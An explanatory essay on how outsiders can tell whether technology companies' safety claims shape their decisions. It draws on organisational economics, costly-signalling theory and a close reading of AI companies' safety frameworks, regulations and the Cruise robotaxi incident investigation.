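# How outsiders can tell whether a technology company's safety claims carry weight in its decisions

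## What safety claims and decision rights are, and why they can differ

Companies that run robotaxis, build aircraft or train AI models commonly tell the public that safety comes first. Such a claim is a stated priority, which is what a company says about how safety ranks among its aims. A decision right is the recognised power to take, block, halt or reverse a particular decision, such as the launch of a product. A company can state that safety is a priority without giving a decision right to anyone who speaks for safety. According to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the robotaxi company's safety and engineering teams raised the question of grounding the fleet the day after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and two executives decided against it.

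Most of the ideas that explain how technology companies' safety claims can differ from their decisions are older than the companies themselves. They come from economists, sociologists and psychologists who wrote about factories, schools, army units and job applicants.

### The ladder of decision rights

Suppose a company plans to launch a product on 1 March, but its head of safety would rather wait until June. How much her view matters depends on which decision right she holds over the launch date.

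| Right | What it means for the launch date | If she wants June and others want March |
|---|---|---|
| Be informed | She learns the date before the public does | March |
| Be consulted | Managers must ask for her view before they fix the date | March, after a meeting |
| Recommend | She puts her own date and reasons before whoever decides | The decider chooses |
| Approve | The launch needs her signature | No launch until she signs |
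| Veto | The launch goes ahead unless she blocks it | No launch, if she objects in time |
| Halt (stop authority) | She can order the product withdrawn once it is out | A launch in March, then a withdrawal |
| Override | The holder can set aside someone else's veto or halt | Whoever holds the override chooses |

Approval and veto can both keep the product off the market, but they have different results when she gives no answer. If her tests are unfinished on 28 February and she has not responded, the launch goes ahead if she only has a veto, but not if it needs her approval. A loose claim such as "Safety reviews every launch" doesn't show which right she has, because it fits at least four of the rungs.

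Stop authority is harder to use than the authority to refuse approval, though it can look stronger because it works on something already running. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss who lets a project start without prior approval and can stop it later at a loss. She steps in only when the gain from stopping exceeds that loss, and lets smaller mistakes continue. A head of safety who can withdraw a product but could not have blocked its launch will probably behave the same way.

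The power to override a safety veto matters most when the person who holds it also wants the March launch. The veto is then closer to a strong recommendation. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) argues that every decision right delegated inside a firm has this weakness, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate. Formal authority therefore sits only at the top, and delegation is a promise that lasts as long as both sides find it worth keeping. In Aghion and Tirole's account, however, a contract, a corporate charter, custom or the law can give a subordinate the right to make a specific decision. An outsider can therefore check whether anything beyond the chief executive's goodwill protects a safety veto.

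### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, information separates the two.

A boss and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike at the start. Each spends effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and whoever fails learns nothing. The boss holds the formal authority. If she has learned the facts, she picks the project she likes best, whatever he proposes. If she has not and he has, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. He then has real authority and no formal authority, and this happens with probability

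(1 − E) × e.

For example, the boss could be a chief executive, the subordinate a safety team without a veto, and the project a launch date. If E = 0.3 and e = 0.6, the chief executive decides from her own knowledge 30% of the time. The safety team effectively decides 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6), more often than she does. In the remaining 28% of cases, neither side knows enough, and in the model nothing goes ahead.

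By the same arithmetic, a veto can give its holder little real control. Suppose the head of safety has the final say over the date but so few staff that she learns the facts one time in ten, while the team that built the product learns them nine times in ten. The product team effectively decides when it knows the facts and she doesn't, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though she signs off and is formally in charge.

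Neither number applies directly to a real company. The 42% assumes a boss with no favourite until she investigates. A chief executive who has already announced a 1 March launch has a favourite, and will not approve a proposal for June merely because she lacks the facts to dispute it. The 81% is fragile because, as Aghion and Tirole explain in a footnote, an uninformed boss loses all her power only because she would rather have some project than none. If one of the options would do real damage, and the subordinate has evidence she can check, she can refuse everything until he has ruled that option out. A head of safety whose default answer is "no launch" is in this position. She needs the product team's test results but does not have to produce them herself.

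E and e also depend on who holds the authority. The subordinate in the model works harder at finding out when his findings are more likely to be followed, so he investigates less under a boss who often intervenes. On this account, a safety team that expects to be overruled will put less effort into looking for problems. If the subordinate and the boss want sufficiently different things, he also does better to withhold what he knows when she could use it against him. A safety veto may therefore have the drawback of making the product team less forthcoming. Aghion and Tirole show that time pressure weakens oversight too: the shorter a product's commercial life, the less carefully the boss checks and the more likely she is to rubber-stamp the subordinate's proposal.

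### Stated and enacted priority

*A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) describes how employees judge the importance of safety where they work. Their shared view is called the safety climate. Employees face many policies, some of which contradict each other, and no single procedure shows which of two aims ranks higher. So they watch for patterns in what managers do when safety competes with speed. If supervisors repeatedly ignore safety problems, or deal with them only when production allows, workers conclude that safety has low priority and that speed will be rewarded, even if the written policy has not changed.

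Dov Zohar says in Canadian HR Reporter's *Production often takes priority over safety* that a safety vision statement may hang on the wall, but managers judge workers on "how much they produce and how fast they produce it".

Zohar and Luria describe their 2004 study of army field units, where safety sometimes conflicted with the mission. The share of those conflicts that a unit's leaders settled in favour of safety predicted how high a priority soldiers thought safety was, and the consistency of the leaders' decisions predicted how much the soldiers agreed about this.

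Launch decisions show a company's priorities only when safety and schedule conflict. If a company meets ten launch dates with products nobody had doubts about, outsiders learn nothing about which it puts first. If safety staff wanted to delay four of the ten launches and got one delay, that record is better evidence of the company's priorities than its policy is.

The research mostly concerns workers' physical safety, and a firm that protects its own staff could still be careless with the public. Zohar and Luria also found real differences between groups in a single organisation, because supervisors have discretion. An engineer's accurate description of one team may therefore be misleading about the company.

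A safety department can exist for years with little influence on these conflicts, even if nobody is lying. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them, whether or not the structures help with the work. Their examples include safety departments, safety programmes and No Smoking signs, which protect an organisation from charges of negligence "regardless of their enforcement". Inspecting such a structure closely would only expose the gap between it and daily practice, so organisations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They leave goals vague, avoid collecting data on results and turn evaluation into ceremony.

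Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. The people involved mostly act in good faith, and their commitment to the official structure can lead them to make things work informally behind it. Meyer and Rowan also thought the extent of decoupling varies. Where customers can easily judge the output, they inspect it, and an organization's survival depends on its efficiency. Decoupling is common where output is hard to appraise, and they list research and development units as an example. A company whose main risks are rare, new, or visible only to its own engineers is a good candidate for decoupling.

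Their theory also predicts that organisations in one industry will look alike on paper but differ considerably in practice. If so, an outsider who compares organisation charts will miss most of the differences between them.

### Costly signals and the likelihood ratio

To tell careful companies from indifferent ones, an outsider needs to observe something that only the careful ones do. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when an observable act can separate two kinds of people, using hiring as the example. An employer can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. A quantity y of education costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

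The less productive applicant skips education if 1 > 2 − y\*, so y\* must be above 1. The more productive applicant acquires it if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, so y\* must be below 2. Between those limits, education sorts the applicants perfectly, even though it teaches them nothing in this example. If y\* is below 1, everyone acquires education, and if y\* is above 2, nobody does. If education cost both kinds of applicant the same, they would make the same choice at every level of y\*, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

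An expensive safety measure is evidence that a company cares about safety only if it would burden an indifferent company more than a careful one. A lavish safety conference costs both the same, so it doesn't help outsiders tell them apart. A binding promise to postpone any launch that fails an outside test does help, because a careful company would have postponed anyway and gives up little, while an indifferent one would have to delay launches it would otherwise have gone ahead with. Such a promise is a costly signal, meaning an act that a company indifferent to safety would lose too much by imitating.

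In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI and sorted such signals by when the price falls due:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment, for instance to test models, that is embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, as with large investments in testing facilities.
- Installment costs come later and keep coming, as with continuing verification of a system.
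- Reducible costs come at the start, but the company can earn them back, as with work on models whose inner workings people can interpret.

Only the first mechanism, a public commitment, depends on somebody noticing a breach, because a company loses nothing by breaking a commitment if no outsider can tell. Quek (2020) tested the same four mechanisms experimentally in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* and found that each could raise credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs could when the costs were low. An audience can still be wrong about a claim it finds credible.

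Real signals are less reliable than education is in Spence's model. Some careful companies don't send them, and some indifferent ones do. The likelihood ratio accounts for this by dividing the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if safety has real weight in the company by the probability of seeing it if it doesn't. Employers in Spence's model similarly revise their beliefs about applicants as they see results.

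Suppose, using invented figures, that an outsider thinks there is a 25% chance that safety has real weight at a company, which is odds of 1 to 3. The company publishes a statement that safety comes first. If 95% of companies where safety has weight would do so, and 90% of the others, the statement multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the chance from 25% to 26%. Then the outsider learns that the company delayed a profitable launch by three months because its head of safety objected. If 40% of companies where safety has weight would have had such an episode by now, and 5% of the others, the ratio is 8. Multiplying the original odds by 8 gives 8 to 3, or a 73% chance.

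If the outsider had looked and found no such delay, the ratio would have been 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63, and the estimate would have dropped from 25% to 17%. The absence of a rare event is weak evidence because even most careful companies would not have had one yet.

### What outsiders can and cannot normally see

Outsiders can read a company's published policies, its executives' titles, its filings with regulators and, if it sells shares to the public, its reports to investors. They can see when products come out and whether an announced date slips. Sometimes a lawsuit, an official inquiry or a departing employee reveals more.

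Outsiders normally cannot see who was in the room, what the safety staff recommended or how much the person who signed knew. In the model's terms, formal authority is often written down, but E and e almost never are. Finding out can take a large investigation. To establish what Cruise had told officials about a single accident, a law firm with unlimited access to the company interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents.

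Outside approval does not always show that a company's safety claims affect its decisions, because the reliability of that approval depends largely on the inspection behind it. Meyer and Rowan observed that accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies often take an organisation's credentials at face value because doing so is more comfortable and more stable than inspecting.

Even a complete record of decisions would be hard to interpret. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that people hold back proposals they know will be rejected. If a head of safety has never vetoed a launch, she may be powerless, or the product teams may have learned not to bring her launches she would refuse.

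## Reading a published safety framework to find who decides

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which risks it tests its models for and what must happen before it trains or releases a model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research centre GovAI. Frameworks mostly cover tests and safeguards, and the few sentences on who decides are often scattered.

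An outsider can collect those sentences by taking each promise in turn and writing down eight things:

- the decision it covers, such as further training, use by the company's own staff, or release to the public
- the trigger, meaning the event or finding that brings the rule into play
- who recommends
- who decides
- who can block the decision before it takes effect
- who can override the decider, or override a block
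- who learns of the decision, and whether before or after it takes effect
- who can rewrite the rule

If the company gives no answer, the entry stays blank. A blank usually means the chief executive decides, since in practice the chief executive holds any power not assigned to someone else.

### A worked record

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, describes a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders who recommend safeguards. It states that "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations" and that the board's Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight of these decisions".

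The first step is to identify which decision a passage covers. In the sentence about "these recommendations", the phrase refers to the level and type of safeguards a model needs, so the sentence is only indirectly about launch dates. An appendix separately gives leadership the final decision on whether to deploy.

The sentence contains no trigger, but two appear just before it. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company also requires safeguards during development. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to reach Critical, because it can find and exploit unknown security flaws.

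The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to leadership, which makes the decisions. The appendix defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, so "leadership" can be one person.

It is harder to tell who can block a launch, because "oversight" could mean anything from reading reports to stopping a release. The appendix lets the committee review decisions and demand information, and it lets the board reverse a decision. *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* (Peters, 2024) reported that the committee would have authority "along with the full board" to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. This wording leaves unclear whether the committee could delay a release alone. Either way, the directors can veto a release, but the company does not need their approval to go ahead.

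The board committee can use its power to block a release only if it knows about the release. Peters reported that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The entry for who learns of the decision is therefore "the board committee, from the people whose decision it reviews".

Changes to the framework go through the same procedure as other decisions: the Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides.

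The finished record also helps readers interpret criticism of the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. Strictly speaking, the group only makes recommendations, so leadership has no decision to override. Adopting the proposal would be a larger change than the word "override" suggests, because it would give the group a right of approval that it has never had.

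### Three AI frameworks and a robotaxi company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. It gives roles to a Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees outside the company's management. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached its third version in September 2025.

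| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Safeguards and release; at Critical, also safeguards during development | Whether the risk assessment is adequate, and the development and release plans that follow from it | Whether the case for a model's safety is adequate for release and, for some risks, for large-scale internal use |
| Trigger | A model reaches High or Critical | A Risk Report, every three to six months | A model reaches a "critical capability level" |
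| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, with comments from other staff | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate" governance body |
| Can block or override | The board can reverse the decision | The board and the Trust must approve in one special case | The same governance body can find the case inadequate |
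| Learns of it | Board committee, from leadership | Board and Trust, after approval; the public, with redactions | Government authorities, for some serious unmitigated risks |
| Rewrites the rule | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The board, on a proposal from the two deciders and in consultation with the Trust | Google DeepMind, with no particular post responsible |

Anthropic is the most specific of the three about who decides, but it doesn't explain what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree. The officer has a veto if both must agree, but is an adviser if the chief executive prevails. The officer's listed duties include approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions, which supports the veto reading, though Anthropic doesn't define "relevant".

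The special case in Anthropic's column concerns marginal risk, the argument that the company's models add little to a danger other developers are creating anyway. If that argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic doesn't say who judges whether the role is major. If the chief executive and the officer do, they also decide whether the board and the Trust get a vote.

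Another clause in the same policy shows how to avoid this problem. Anthropic must commission an outside review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that too much is missing, so no single executive can prevent a review by denying that the redactions matter. The capability condition is weaker, since a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it is.

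Anthropic also publishes its Risk Reports on a regular schedule rather than with every model. When it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must analyse that model's risks separately. To find out who approved a particular launch, an outsider would need both that analysis and the periodic report, and neither has to record who objected.

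Google DeepMind's framework is the least specific about who decides. The February 2025 version gave three internal councils, joined by "and/or", as examples of "appropriate" bodies. An outsider can conclude that some committee has to find the safety case adequate, but cannot tell which committee, who sits on it or whether a more senior executive could reverse its decision.

The robotaxi company Waymo defines its decision more narrowly. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, sets out criteria for approving a new release of automated driving software. The review assesses the risk that remains in each release candidate, so it is triggered whenever engineers want to put new software on the road. Nobody has to decide first whether the software has become dangerous enough to need a review, which makes the rule harder to avoid than one that depends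 on a capability threshold.

The Waymo paper, however, is weaker as a promise than any of the AI frameworks. Favarò and colleagues offer the criteria as guidance, informed by Waymo's experience, that other developers can adapt. They do not commit Waymo to holding back a release that fails the criteria, so Waymo could change its practice without amending anything it has published.

### Wording that hides the decider

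"Oversee" is probably the least informative verb in these documents. OpenAI uses it for the Safety Advisory Group, whose advice leadership can reject, and uses "oversight" for the board committee above leadership. Summaries can add to the confusion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the policy archive AGORA, describes the group in the 2023 version as overseeing "safety measures and decision-making", which sounds like control over launches. A simple check is to replace "oversee" with each term on the ladder of decision rights, from "be informed" to "override". If they all fit the text, the entry should be blank.

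"Consult" is clearer because it describes only one level of authority. In Anthropic's policy, the choice between "consult" and "approve" determines who can block a decision. The board must approve changes to the policy, while the Trust only has to be consulted. When Anthropic chooses outside reviewers, it must consult the board and get the Trust's approval. The Trust can therefore reject a reviewer, but neither clause lets it stop the board from rewriting the policy that gives it that right.

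Some sentences state an obligation without saying who is responsible for it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) The decision and the trigger are unusually clear, but OpenAI didn't specify who would judge the documents or who could stop the run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework that would codify the practice. Two months later, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it reported that it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

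Even when it is clear who decides, the triggers for a decision can be vague. OpenAI has to "sufficiently" minimise risks, and Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Whoever judges what is sufficient or strong effectively makes the decision. A critic on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2024, complained that safeguards now depended on the personal judgment of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, then the Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than on the results of tests chosen in advance.

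Anthropic made the change because tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers or raise false alarms. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That is plausible in a field where a test can become obsolete within months. But an outsider with the test result can see whether the company broke a rule based on a numerical threshold, which isn't possible when the rule relies on judgment. The Future of Life Institute accordingly asked OpenAI, in its index, for measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce.

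Clauses about competitors make a company's duty depend on what other companies do. Anthropic's policy contains three:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if it has to.
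- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

A company with several close rivals will rarely be in the first situation, and one reckless rival rules out the second. The evidence is mostly about other companies' unreleased models, so outsiders can hardly check it. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies.

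OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar clauses. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it commits to checking first that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to acknowledging the change publicly. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause is easier to monitor because the company has to announce when it uses it.

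### How Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026

Until February 2026, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic presented its policy as a promise to the public not to train or release a model that could do catastrophic damage unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The policy defined capability levels and the protections each required. If a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause.

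Anthropic's framework had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version was broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The clause was in a footnote, so readers who recorded only the main promise would have missed it.

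Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing protections whatever its competitors did. It moved several stronger ones, including security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced Risk Reports, in which it explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that it calls public but "not hard commitments".

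Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot control the total risk. If it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

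Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He acknowledged that people could easily get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". Some readers thought that impression was fair. One of them, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post, quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said developers would delay deployment or development "if needed" to get safeguards ready in time. The commenter conceded that this didn't explicitly promise a pause when nobody else was pausing, but found it odd to assume an unstated exception for that case.

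Williams and Freund were also worried at first. A pause promise makes releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to a company's reputation, and they doubted that admitting to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report would provoke the same reaction. By dropping the promise, Anthropic had, in CSET's terms, untied its hands. Williams and Freund also pointed out that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

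They nevertheless came to a more positive view, mainly because they thought the Roadmap and Risk Reports made the company more transparent and helped compensate for the changes. Losing the pause promise also worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If Anthropic wasn't going to keep the promise, they preferred that it drop the promise openly. Otherwise it would eventually have had to use the escape clause, and would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deployed a model above a certain capability.

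Their argument about honesty is persuasive, but outsiders can no longer compare the company's decisions with a rule about when to stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made those decisions before version 3.0 and still do, but outsiders now have to judge them mostly against the executives' own published reasoning.

Four revisions followed within five months:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified how Anthropic would recognise automated AI research, and stated that the company remains free to pause even where the policy doesn't require it.
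- Version 3.2 (29 April) allowed the Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report, required its approval of the reviewers, and entitled it to regular briefings.
- Version 3.3 (26 May) revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and refined the rules on when to publish an analysis of a single model.
- Version 3.4 (8 July) required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. It also reduced the guaranteed readership of the unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

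Only version 3.2 gave anyone outside management a new decision right. Every company already has the freedom to pause described in version 3.1. Version 3.4 gave the public more information about redactions but allowed the company to show the full report to fewer of the employees who might notice a problem. Anthropic explained that some sensitive information needed tighter control as the company grew.

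The Roadmap does let outsiders check some progress. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed one goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards, and compared the results with those from its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find such weaknesses. Anthropic itself judged that it had met the goal, but it used a standard it had published beforehand.

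Anthropic amended some of its rules shortly before or after they caused difficulty. In its public log, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The revised policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating a higher security standard, it narrowed the group of insiders the standard had to protect against. On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold two weeks later.

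These dates don't show bad faith. People who write detailed rules for a new technology tend to discover their mistakes when they first have to apply them, and Anthropic published a report on that model's sabotage risks even though it had concluded that the old rule didn't require one. A careful company and an indifferent one might both have amended their rules at these moments, so the timing is only weak evidence of which kind a company is. But the dates show that a threshold in a voluntary policy may be changed or dropped before a model reaches it. That is a reason for outsiders to save each version and compare it with the next, which Anthropic makes easier by publishing marked-up copies of several revisions.

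A company can also take safety measures that its framework doesn't mention. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described several voluntary steps that Anthropic hoped to "formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes them, it can drop them without amending its framework or asking the board to approve a change.

### What the law makes companies publish

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows these processes, but it doesn't have to name the person who decides.

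Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

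The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security comes closest to requiring the eight entries. Companies that sign must assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing independent assurance that it is effective. They must also give the people responsible adequate staff, money and information. However, the full framework goes to the European AI Office, and the public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders may therefore be unable to read the most informative account of who is responsible.

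Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written separate documents for these rules. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and explained that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance framework. An outsider should keep a separate record for each document, because breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary one may not carry the same legal penalty.

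The legal documents need the same careful reading. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year, and that leaders such as the Head of Safety Systems and the general counsel can propose updates. Knowing who can propose an update doesn't establish who approves it.

### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that companies should have: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from the teams that run the controls,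 the internal team that checks them, and the outside auditor, and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. The Accord creates no legal duties, although President Trump called it morally binding.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place. The wording on the board committee is softer, as the companies "will aim to" have it meet by that date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

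These commitments are clear about who learns of problems. The auditors' findings are supposed to go straight to directors, who would then depend less on what executives choose to tell them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this raises E, the chance that the people with formal authority know the facts. The commitments do not name anyone who can block a launch. The committee's duty to ensure that the company fixes problems comes closest to such a power, but the Accord does not require a company to postpone a release until it has fixed them.

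## Reading a post-incident investigation to find who decided

Outsiders can learn from a thorough accident investigation who actually made the decisions, not just who was supposed to make them under the company's policy, because investigators may read messages and meeting notes that the company would never otherwise publish. However, the company under investigation often hires the investigators, chooses their questions or removes text from their report, so readers should find out how an investigation was set up before they rely on it.

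### Four questions to ask first

The answers are usually in the opening pages, under headings such as "scope" and "limitations":

- Who commissioned the investigation? It could be the company, its owner, a customer or a public body, such as the federal agency that investigated a fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018.
- What was in scope? If a decision is missing from the report, perhaps nobody asked the investigators about it.
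- What access did the investigators have? Those who can search a company's messages themselves depend less on its goodwill than those who receive a selection.
- Who could edit the report or hold it back?

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the robotaxi company Cruise after the crash of 2 October 2023. According to the report Cruise filed, the firm's clients were Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM). They hired the firm on 25 October, the day after California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars.

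The firm's task was to find out what Cruise had told regulators about the crash. It did not assess the safety of the cars or the company's safety processes, which it considered a job for engineers. As a result, the decision on whether to ground the fleet takes up one paragraph of a 105-page report.

The investigation's strength was its access. The firm could see any document and approach any employee, and it interviewed 88 people. But it interviewed no regulators, and some former employees declined to talk after Cruise laid them off.

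The report was a confidential legal document, so Cruise and GM might have kept it private, but a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to attach it to a settlement filing. Cruise released it on 25 January 2024, five days before the deadline, with much of the technical appendix blacked out.

### A decision record for Cruise

A decision record has one row for each decision and five columns: the time, what people knew, who proposed what, who decided, and who was overruled. Time-stamped messages and notes are the best evidence of what people knew, because people's memories change once they learn the outcome.

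At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The record below combines Quinn Emanuel's findings with blogger Dan Luu's text version of the firm's timeline. Kyle Vogt was Cruise's chief executive and Gil West its chief operating officer.

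| Time | What people knew | Who proposed what | Who decided | Who was overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Oct, about 1 a.m. | Cruise had a 14-second video that ended before the dragging | Vogt cut a 4-second clip showing only the Nissan's collision. The head of government affairs wanted regulators to see it first, but two of his colleagues wanted to show more | The teams briefing regulators, who later chose the full 45-second video | The head of government affairs |
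| 3 Oct, 6:45 a.m. | An engineer had reported the dragging at 3:45, and a meeting of over 100 people had discussed it at 6:00 | The head of communications advised against correcting what Cruise had told the press | The senior leadership team, including Vogt | Nobody on record |
| 3 Oct, 9:05 a.m. | A deputy general counsel called the dragging the "biggest issue" | Staff planned to play the full video to federal regulators and wait for questions | The staff preparing the briefing | Nobody on record |
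| 3 Oct, 12:40 p.m. | Engineers had charted how the car moved forward and dragged the pedestrian | Safety and engineering teams raised the question of grounding the fleet until a quick fix was ready | Vogt and West, who refused | The safety and engineering teams, if they favoured grounding |
| 3 Oct, 2:37 p.m. | Senior leaders knew of the dragging, but the paralegal writing the federal accident report did not | The paralegal's draft left the dragging out | A deputy general counsel and a communications director had to approve it | Nobody on record |
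| 3 Oct, by 6:05 p.m. | Federal and state regulators had not asked about the dragging | Some employees later suggested keeping a smaller crisis group | Vogt and West, who disbanded the crisis team | The employees who wanted a smaller group |
| 10–13 Oct | The DMV had asked for complete video by 11 October | Staff debated what to hand over and when | Legal and government affairs staff, who waited until 13 October | Nobody on record |
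| 24 Oct | The DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency | Vogt asked the DMV's director not to suspend the permit | The DMV, which suspended it | Vogt |

In the 12:40 entry, Quinn Emanuel wrote that the teams "raised the question" of grounding the fleet, which is weaker than recommending it. Even if they did recommend it, they seem to have had at most a right to be consulted. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone below the two executives could have grounded the fleet.

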